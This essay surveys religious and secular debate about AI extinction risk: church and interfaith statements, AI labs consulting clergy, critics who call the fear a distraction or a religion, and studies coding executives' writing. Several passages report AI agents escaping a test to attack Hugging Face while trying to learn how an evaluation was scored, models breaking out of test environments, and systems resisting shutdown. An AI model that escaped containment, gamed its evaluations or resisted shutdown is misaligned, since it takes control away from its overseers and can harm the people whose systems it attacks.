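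Gavin Merrifield, who heads the British organisation Christians in Science, was less inclined to trust them. He told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about companies that began calling for caution just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky, when outsiders had been calling for it for years. Financial motives may well explain the timing of some chief executives' statements, but they don't explain Jacob Coxon, who resigned and left the industry. If outsiders with nothing to sell gave the same warning earlier, that is a reason to take it seriously, whoever repeats it now.

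Two other scientists the newspaper interviewed doubted the risk of extinction. John Wyatt called it "overblown" but thought that powerful agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. Amodei had just written something fairly similar, warning that within a year, a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could hypothetically take over the entire internet.

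David Watts, a biophysicist, called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth that rests on a materialist worldview. He argued that robots need electricity, whereas humanity lived without it for millennia, and that rival superintelligent factions would probably destroy one another. Neither point is very reassuring. Fewer than two billion people were alive when the first power stations opened, and more than eight billion now depend on powered pumps, fertiliser factories and refrigerators. People living among warring superintelligences would also not be safe just because the machines were fighting each other.

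All the Christians interviewed by *Evangelicals Now* agreed that simply rejecting AI was not the answer, though hardly anyone proposes doing so. In the same weeks, 70 British MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to work for an international ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would still let hospitals and missionaries use the AI they have, so a Christian could support it without rejecting AI altogether.

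### Worship instead of rebellion

James McGrath, an American biblical scholar who blogs on Patheos as religionprof, thinks people are afraid of the wrong thing. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (religionprof, 2026), he writes that his big concern is "that humans will treat the work of their hands as divine", rather than that a sentient machine will rebel. A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (religionprof, 2026), he told readers "This Is Not Skynet", referring to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and pointed them to "the Humans Holding the Keys".

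A writer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, develops the idea from the same psalm about idols that the Vatican used. Christians believe that God made people in his image, so the writer calls AI, as an image of humanity, "a broken image of a broken image". The writer says it may outperform any single person but lacks consciousness and moral agency. On this view, making AI also harms its makers, because the psalmist warned that people who make idols become like them.

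McGrath's contrast is incomplete, because a system can escape control without being sentient or rebelling. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, found that about 700 agents had joined it and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scored. The attack didn't require anyone to worship the agents, and METR's finding doesn't depend on whether they felt anything. "The humans holding the keys" fairly describes the people who should have contained them.

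Each of the two dangers can also make the other worse. An official who never questions an AI's answers will give it access that a sceptic would refuse, which is roughly how opponents of a handover expect people to lose control. A church that taught its members not to revere machines might therefore improve safety somewhat, whatever it believed about superintelligence.

Some Christian warnings that sound like warnings of an AI takeover are about how AI is used now. John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and defender of Christianity, said that technology can become a "very dangerous master", but part of his worry was a generation losing touch with Scripture, as Klett reports in *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox*. *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises*, a column in The Christian Century, describes workers and the environment as victims already being sacrificed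 on the altar.

### Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist statements

Muslim, Jewish, Buddhist and Hindu leaders have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which a Vatican academy launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. The Islamic jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah and Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, signed in 2023. The Buddhist and Hindu leaders signed in July 2024, at a meeting in Hiroshima. The signatories want AI to be transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. These demands concern systems already in use, such as a program that sorts job applications, and don't cover what a developer should do if nobody knows how to make a system reliable.

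Buddhist and Muslim ethics contain principles that could apply to future AI as well as to present uses. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argues from Buddhist teaching that an action is good if it leads to freedom from suffering, and concludes that people should use facial recognition only if somebody can show that it reduces suffering or promotes well-being. Applied to superintelligence, the same rule would put the burden of proof on the builder, much as the 2025 petition does. Muslim jurists traditionally say that Islamic law exists to protect religion, life, intellect, family and property. An ethicist can use that list to criticise addictive apps or surveillance, and the protection of life would seem to rule out taking a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody.

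The best-known Jewish image, the golem, is about loss of control. In legend, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague made a servant of clay and brought it to life with the name of God. He forgot to remove the name before the Sabbath, and the golem ran wild until he tore the name away. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, retold the story in 1965 at the naming of an Israeli computer, Golem I. He ended by telling the machine and its maker to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". Scholem was joking, and spoke as a scholar rather than a religious authority. In his story the rabbi could still stop the golem, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could not shut down a superintelligence.

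### Laboratories consult the clergy

Companies were asking religious leaders for advice well before the summer's news. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders to a two-day summit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. They discussed how Claude should respond to grieving users and whether an AI could be a "child of God". Brian Green, a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University, thought the company had realised that its power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom". He told Scientific American, which published *The pope is warning about AI*, that the aim was to help refine Claude's constitution. Anthropic can't write a rule for every case, so it tries to give the model a good disposition.

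In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*, Green says some of the guests wondered at first whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. The company had quarrelled with the Pentagon, and President Trump's allies in the industry accused it of lobbying for excessive regulation. Green came away convinced that the staff were sincere, but he admitted that some sessions were awkward and that participants were left asking "what do we do with this information".

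Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company had met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It also describes an experiment that came out of one session, in which scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor or sponsor can act as a person's external conscience. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool that it could call in the middle of a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude used it just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making loop, misaligned behaviour became markedly rarer on several internal tests.

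The experiment is clever but hard to interpret. Anthropic gives no figures and says it doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. Testing a tool that returned unrelated text, such as a weather report, would help to separate the two. The reminder might also have alerted Claude that someone was testing its ethics. The result doesn't show much about religion's contribution either, since the idea came up in a discussion with scholars of neuroscience and character.

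A broader effort began in New York in the spring, when Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies met Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox, Latter-day Saint and other representatives for a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) describes plans for further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and a partner in the project, hopes it will produce norms that companies will follow, because "regulation can't keep up", though nobody could fine a company for breaking them. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, pointed to another difficulty, which is that religious communities "see priorities differently".

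Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that she would rather judge companies by their conduct and incentives than by their sincerity. She also worries that religious language gives leaders "more leverage to inspire obedience in followers". Her worry applies at least as much to a company's own staff as to its customers.

### The anthropologist's objection

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, thinks the companies have misunderstood what religion is. In an Associated Press report published as Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), he describes a conventional view of religion "as a rule book", from which an engineer could extract moral principles. That view suits traditions built around scripture, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Followers of many other traditions don't regard them primarily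 as systems of ethics. Keane argues that if developers extract principles from all of them, they will favour some faiths and distort others.

This objection applies especially to Sam Altman's statement in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". If the weights follow population, Christians and Muslims together supply more than half the total, and Sikhs about a third of one per cent. If they follow the amount of text online, English speakers gain still more. Some disagreements also have no compromise that both sides would accept. Jains, for example, refuse to kill animals, whereas Muslims slaughter them for a major festival.

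Anthropic says that it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition, and asks religious thinkers how good character forms instead of collecting their rules. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who attended one of its meetings, was impressed by how rigorously the staff engaged with religion. This engagement answers part of Keane's complaint. But he and other scholars also stress that believers form their character through ritual and relationships, including fasting, mourning and raising children together. Although Claude can describe fasting in great detail, it can't form its character that way because it can't go hungry.

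## Critics who call fear of AI a distraction or a religion

Keane thinks AI companies misunderstand religion, while other critics think the companies and many of the people who fear them have started one. In an older objection, researchers who study discrimination and labour argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming.

### Exploitation, power and accountability

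The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which likens language models to parrots because the models string words together by probability without understanding them. Three days after the letter appeared, four of the paper's authors publicly rejected it.

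Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's recommendations they agreed with, such as labelling synthetic media. They complained that the letter ignored the harm AI was already doing. In their account, companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few firms, synthetic images and text reproduce old prejudices and make it harder to know what is true, and power becomes more concentrated. They wanted to hear from people such as immigrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produce. Timnit Gebru told Time that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with "no humans involved", which she called part of an effort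 to hide what is going on.

Gebru and colleagues use the language of justice, as labour and civil rights campaigners have long done, and it assigns blame directly. They write that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that accountability lies with the builders. In the one-sentence statement on extinction, published two months later, the danger comes "from AI". Gebru and colleagues hold that nobody should profit by exploiting others, and that the people a technology affects most should have a say in it. They want regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products put out.

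The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both reject leaving the decision to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues also deny that the race towards larger models is "a preordained path", which is a good answer to Amodei's claim that powerful AI was probably inevitable. But the two sides disagree about what is urgent. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

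The reply's dismissal of "powerful digital minds" as imaginary is the part that has aged worst. It was defensible in 2023, but a swarm of AI agents has since attacked Hugging Face, the company Mitchell worked for when she signed the reply. Those agents were powerful, whether or not they were minds. The demand for accountability has held up better, since OpenAI built the agents and ran the test they escaped from.

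Some of these critics have not changed their position. In May 2026, two months before the attack, Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, mocked Senator Bernie Sanders for a "descent into doomerism" after he hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. The charge of distraction fits Sanders awkwardly, because he has spent his career on wages and inequality and did not have to give them up to worry about extinction.

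### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres also asked why anyone wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They attribute the goal to a group of related outlooks, which they named TESCREAL in 2023. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. The first four share the hope that technology will carry humanity beyond its present limits. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to a movement that tries to reason more accurately, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is its best-known writer. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, and longtermists give great weight to the many people who may live in the far future.

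Gebru and Torres argue that these outlooks are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, the movement to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they say that the eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

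Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins are weak evidence about whether it is true. Eugenicists founded much of modern statistics, and researchers who measure racial bias in algorithms still use their tests. Origins also don't show what people want now. Torres has written that the visions of accelerationists and effective altruists are "more or less identical". That may be true of the distant future they hope for, but they give governments opposite advice about whether to allow a training run. Bristow and colleagues report that people who work on alignment consider the label unfair, and that some outsiders agree it lumps together separate ideas.

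The remedy Gebru and Torres propose is more persuasive than their account of the bundle's origins. They urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols" instead of an all-knowing system. A company that took this advice could build a program to predict the shapes of proteins, but not a superintelligence. The signatories of the 2025 petition want much the same, though Gebru and Torres would presumably place many of them in the bundle.

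### Testing the distraction argument

According to the distraction argument, fear of extinction takes attention, money and political effort away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out its premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The premises are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it comes at the expense of addressing present harms.

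Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument that fear of AI is a distraction. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than fear of AI, and probably explains much of the fear as well. Technology executives already had money and influence, and tobacco and energy executives used theirs to play risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are possible. For instance, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing about existential risk.

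Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and their paper gives so few examples that a critic could choose others. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) uses one of the same examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, to reach the opposite conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order because it covered bias, fraud and job losses. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, complains that its most forceful obligations applied to very large models, including future ones. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over whether mentioning a harm is worth much without a duty to prevent it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

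*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of the argument. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

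The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column shows which ones remained significant after a correction for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
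| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harms would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
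| Immediate harms would matter | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only the 0.42-point drop looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about immediate harms. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

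This is good evidence about how headlines affect readers, but weaker evidence about governments and charities. A participant could raise both ratings without giving anything up, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation that funds one project often has to turn down another. Participants also read five headlines once, while the critics complain about years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Emma Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

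Luccioni and LaCroix published a newer version of the argument in November 2026. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* describes fear of AI as an upside-down moral panic. In the classic kind described by the sociologist Stanley Cohen, newspapers and officials exaggerate a threat and blame an unpopular group. With AI, they argue, company leaders spread the alarm themselves, because saying that a product could destroy civilisation advertises its power. They are right that "AI" is too vague a target. Protesters carry placards about killer robots, surveillance cameras and the water chatbots use, and no single law would deal with all three. But frightening the public is a strange way to sell a product. Luccioni and LaCroix report that New York State and Thailand have halted the building of data centres. Most of that opposition concerns electricity, water and land, but an industry that needs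 planning permission has little reason to make people more hostile.

### Prophets, cults and a digital God

The investor Marc Andreessen was early to call fear of AI a religion. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he writes of "apocalypse cults", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Andreessen (2023) writes that AI is "controlled by people, like any other technology". His main argument, quoted in AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), is that expecting AI to decide to kill humanity is "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being shaped by billions of years of evolution. He also sorts people who want regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the Baptists who sincerely believed in America's ban on alcohol and the bootleggers who made money from it.

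Andreessen's charge of a category error is weak because the fear doesn't depend on machines having an animal's instinct to survive. Swoboda and colleagues explain that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't reach the goal otherwise. The United Nations panel has since reported that laboratory systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, so the evidence so far is against Andreessen's claim about how machines behave.

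O'Sullivan makes the charge from the left. He calls the industry's leaders "prophets" and their warnings "politics masked as predictions". He argues that by warning of catastrophe, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and "minimal regulation". Andreessen thinks the same warnings produce too much regulation, which protects the big laboratories from smaller competitors, including the start-ups his firm invests in. Both men infer a motive from the warnings' effect on regulation, but they disagree about whether the warnings reduce it or increase it. O'Sullivan's account also fits Sam Altman and Elon Musk much better than Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, or Yudkowsky, who has no AI model to sell.

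The investor David Sacks attributes fear of AI to money from outside the laboratories. According to Fortune (2025), he claimed that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had paid for a global campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll does not show what caused that gap. When people called Jacob Coxon's resignation post part of a paid campaign, the newsletter Obsolete replied that no paid campaign could reach so many people so quickly. If one could, it argued, the AI companies would have bought themselves more popularity.

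Cal Newport directs this criticism at the people building AI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that the laboratories' "true believers" take reckless risks because they think they are "summoning a digital God". He compares the test that led to the Hugging Face attack to sending a fleet of experimental cars onto a motorway in the hope that one wins a navigation contest. People who fear superintelligence could accept that this belief is dangerous, but they would dispute his claim that the laboratories are "many, many key technical innovations" away from building superintelligence. A reader replied under the essay that the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had solved it completely by September.

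Joe Lonsdale, who defends Thiel's Antichrist as a model for thinking about power, called fear of AI a religion in September 2026. That month he also argued for AI in a public debate in Dallas against Joe Allen, a former "transhumanism editor" on Steve Bannon's podcast. Allen complained that AI was deranging children and called data centres an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants". Semafor reported the result under the headline *AI loses a Dallas debate*. Allen speaks for populists who distrust Silicon Valley's hopes as much as its products, so his fear can't be explained as Silicon Valley's private religion.

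People who make the charge tend to run together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Fear of AI resembles apocalyptic belief.
2. It descends from apocalyptic belief.
3. It works socially like a faith.
4. No evidence could refute it.

### Resemblance and descent

Scholars who compared ideas about AI to religion began with the optimists. In "Apocalyptic AI", a 2008 article, Robert Geraci studied popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He found that the books shared the main features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, including dissatisfaction with the present world, the expectation of a perfect new one, and new bodies to enjoy it in. Geraci described what they promised as a "fantastic paradise", a phrase quoted in Just Tech.

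In the same essay for Just Tech, Ruby Thelot extends the comparison to people who fear AI, using a pattern of six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. The pattern fits them only loosely. Thelot takes the prophecy and the utopia from people who look forward to superintelligence, and casts the researcher who solves alignment as the rescuer. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, predict that everyone will die, with no new world afterwards, and they want governments to stop the researchers. The pattern also fits many real dangers. Thelot's example of a rescue without God is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and an asteroid on course for Earth would be just as real even though it fits the pattern.

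Thelot concludes that the similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy", and mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. Those failures are evidence against anyone who predicts by the same method, such as adding up numbers in the Book of Daniel, but much weaker evidence against an argument about how developers train machines. The list could also only ever contain failures, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction.

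*Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), by Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, starts with people who use that phrase online when a platform favours their posts or, in one case, when a traveller gets an empty row on a long flight. Singler argues that such talk shows that religious ways of thinking survive in a supposedly secular, technological culture. At a recent debate in Britain, she compared the singularity to the Rapture, with digital technology doing the work of God. But according to The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), she argued that the issue was how people describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, warned at the same event against dismissing the risks because of the language used to describe them.

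The hopes for advanced AI have clearer religious roots than the fears do. Cosmism, the C in TESCREAL, goes back to Nikolai Fyodorov, a Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to raise the dead. Many of the fears rest on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which has a secular origin. The British mathematician and wartime codebreaker I.J. Good proposed it in 1965, when he described machines that design better machines.

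Even a clear religious origin would not make a forecast false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea, partly because it sounded like Genesis. Scientists came to accept the theory, now called the Big Bang, after astronomers found the radiation that such a beginning would have left behind.

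### Whether it works like a faith

The claim about social life has better evidence. Ilya Sutskever's chants and burning effigy at OpenAI looked like ritual. Newport says sources connected to the laboratories have increasingly persuaded him that belief drives the laboratories' recklessness more than money does. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that people who work on alignment come mostly from a narrow set of universities and backgrounds, which would make it easier for them to share a mistake.

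But competition may explain the recklessness just as well as belief does. The reader who cited ARC-AGI-3 also told Newport that models at Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had broken out of their test environments. If that is right, the problem isn't limited to the two companies he considers "weird".

People in this supposed faith also change their minds in public, in both directions, without being expelled. Swoboda and colleagues recall that in 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to kill them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from misuse. Communities with favourite texts, rich patrons and a sense of mission also form around claims that turn out to be true, as the movement against slavery did. Such habits are a reason to check a community's work more carefully.

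### What would count as evidence

Andreessen asks what the testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. This is the most important of the four claims, because an unfalsifiable forecast would give people no information about the world.

Researchers can test the fear of extinction by looking for the steps that would come before it. If the fear is justified, more capable models should more often game their tests, hide their reasoning and resist correction, and researchers should have trouble preventing this. If the fear is exaggerated, misbehaviour should become rarer as models improve, including in situations the models can't recognise as tests. Researchers should also learn to identify a model's goals from its inner workings and predict what it will do. Much of the news of 2026 supported the fear, but a few years of contrary evidence ought to lessen it.

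Fear of AI becomes irrefutable when someone treats a model's good behaviour as proof of cunning. This is inconsistent with probability theory if bad behaviour also counts as evidence of danger. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous goals, and has a test that a dangerous model would fail 60% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the researcher's estimate should fall to about 5%.

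Chance of danger if the model fails: (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 40%

Chance of danger if it passes: (0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.90) = about 5%

Anyone who would worry more if a model failed a test must worry less if it passes. The exception is a model that recognises the test and behaves well because of it. If a dangerous model passes as often as a harmless one, a pass leaves a 10% estimate of danger unchanged rather than raising it, which is a reason to build better tests.

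Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to an unfalsifiable position when they argue that success with weak systems reveals little about the first system able to take over, and they give no date. But their prediction covers only machines built with something like present understanding, so it would no longer apply if scientists could explain why a model has the goals it has. Paul Christiano's estimate of about a 10% risk of takeover next year is easier to test, but testing it is slow because he also puts the chance of no takeover at about 90%. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible at the start, and one puts the risk at 10% every year while the other puts it at 0.1%. After ten years without a takeover, the first would still have about a one-in-four chance of being the more accurate forecaster.

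### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God. If God exists, a believer gains infinite happiness, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the size of the probability makes no difference. Critics who compare fear of AI to this wager mean that people who warn about AI also use the size of a possible disaster to make up for a lack of evidence.

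The comparison fails when the probability is 10%. Someone can ignore future generations, refuse to reason about infinities and still object to a one-in-ten chance of being killed along with their children. More generally, the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned them not to launch. NASA's management aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Shuttles were lost on two of the program's 135 missions.

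Price suggests a very rough upper limit for the risk from AI, based on the airline rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A 10% chance of extinction is a million times higher.

Much smaller probabilities change the argument.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
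| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 |

A risk of one in a million would still justify paying for research, but hardly a treaty that countries enforce with air strikes. At one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is far below one. Such a risk becomes urgent only if we count people who don't exist yet. With 10 quadrillion future people, the expected deaths come to 10,000, and a larger guess at the future population could produce any total one wanted. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. An unarmed mugger promises to save a vast number of lives in return for a wallet, and can always offset the victim's doubt by naming a larger number.

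A one-in-a-trillion chance that AI will destroy humanity may also be offset by a similar chance that banning AI will, by leaving people helpless against some future plague. Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal's wager, since a different god might punish people who believed for the sake of a reward. The objection loses its force if the risk from AI is 10%, because hardly anyone thinks a pause has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody.

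A critic can fairly reply that the 10% is itself a guess, which rightly moves the argument back to machines. Price thinks doubters then carry the heavier burden of proof, just as emergency doctors treat chest pain as a possible heart attack until they can rule one out. His rule helps people decide when to take a risk seriously, but it helps less in choosing a remedy. Keeping a patient in hospital overnight does little harm, whereas halting AI research could delay cures for people who are ill now.

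### Accelerationism as a creed

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, is the accelerationists' best-known text, and it is much closer in form to a statement of faith than anything Yudkowsky has written. Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe" in its 5,200 words; a common English version of the Nicene Creed has four. The manifesto's 15 parts include "The Enemy" and "Becoming Technological Supermen", and the last part lists 56 "Patron Saints". Andreessen calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", the substance that alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold and make people immortal. World of Weird Things' *marc andreessen's i have a demand speech* calls him the "high priest" of a new god.

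By the tests of resemblance and descent, accelerationists look more religious than the people they call cultists, because Geraci's pattern of a flawed world and a coming paradise fits them without adjustment. There is some social evidence too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published a critique of the manifesto, and Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter. But people block each other there every day, so this is weak evidence that accelerationists expel dissenters as a religious group might. None of this makes accelerationism false, for the same reasons that similar evidence doesn't make the fear of AI false.

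Andreessen writes in the manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. No evidence could disprove this, because a believer can always answer that an unsolved problem needs more technology. His more specific claims could turn out to be wrong. For example, he expects AI to cure illnesses and stop pandemics, and doctors will be able to count the lives it saves.

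Andreessen draws his harshest moral conclusion from those future cures. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reports his claim that any pause in AI development that causes preventable deaths "is a form of murder". Murder normally requires an intention to kill, and people who want a pause intend to prevent deaths. If causing deaths by delay were murder, causing them by haste would be too, and a developer who took a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone would be open to the same accusation. Andreessen can avoid this by treating the risk as zero, but he bases that on his category-error argument, which doesn't address a machine that resists being switched off because it has a task to finish.

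## What studies of the texts have measured

To guard against choosing quotations that suit an argument, researchers use coding, which means labelling passages by rules fixed in advance and then counting or comparing the labels. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 do something like this with texts about AI, ranging from a comparison of three manifestos to a study of more than a million tweets. None of them measures how often religious words occur or how they affect an audience, though one has a category called "Cult of Technology".

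### How executives respond to fears

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied how far the writing of AI executives and investors expresses an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. The method is critical discourse analysis. In Norman Fairclough's version, the analyst describes a text's wording, interprets how people produced it and might understand it, and explains it by the power relations around it. Critics say such analysts tend to read their own politics into the texts. To address this, Pérez-Urbina scored every text by the same rules before reading a few closely.

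Pérez-Urbina began with 19 people who control AI companies or their funding, and with 32 essays, opinion articles and book chapters that they had published since 2017. He kept 14 of these texts, two by each of seven authors. Elon Musk had written nothing long enough to qualify, so the sample doesn't include his comparison of AI to summoning a demon.

The "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" has four components, named after earlier critics' terms:

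- Tech Goggles means seeing a social issue as a technical one, for example by reducing fairness to a number.
- Solutionism means expecting a single fix for a complicated problem, such as AI tutors for unequal schools.
- Techno-Chauvinism means believing that technology beats every alternative, whatever the circumstances.
- Cult of Technology means a "quasi-religious confidence" in technology's power, often with a near-perfect future attached.

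Pérez-Urbina's sample sentence is "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind." It gets two labels, "progress driver" under Techno-Chauvinism and "utopian future" under Cult of Technology. Each label carries a weight of 2, and the scores are per 1,000 words. In a 2,000-word essay, that one sentence therefore adds 2 points to the total in favour of the doctrine:

2 labels × weight of 2 ÷ 2 thousand words = 2 points

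Statements that contradict the doctrine add to an opposing total. Two scores then describe the whole text:

Adherence = points for − points against

Balance = the smaller total ÷ both totals together

A text with 10 points for and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance runs from 0, for a completely one-sided text, to 0.5.

The authors differ a good deal. In this table, "for" and "against" refer to the doctrine, not to AI.

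| Author | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, investor | 2023: strongly for, one-sided | 2023: among the highest scores, one-sided |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2024: moderately for | 2024: among the highest scores, one-sided |
| Vinod Khosla, investor | 2017: close to neutral, balanced | 2024: among the highest scores, one-sided |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2020: slightly against, balanced | 2025: among the highest scores, one-sided |
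| Hemant Taneja, investor | 2018: more favourable than in 2022 | 2022: evenly balanced |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | 2023: more favourable than in 2024 | 2024: against, fairly balanced |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023: strongly against, one-sided | 2024: more favourable, but with serious reservations |

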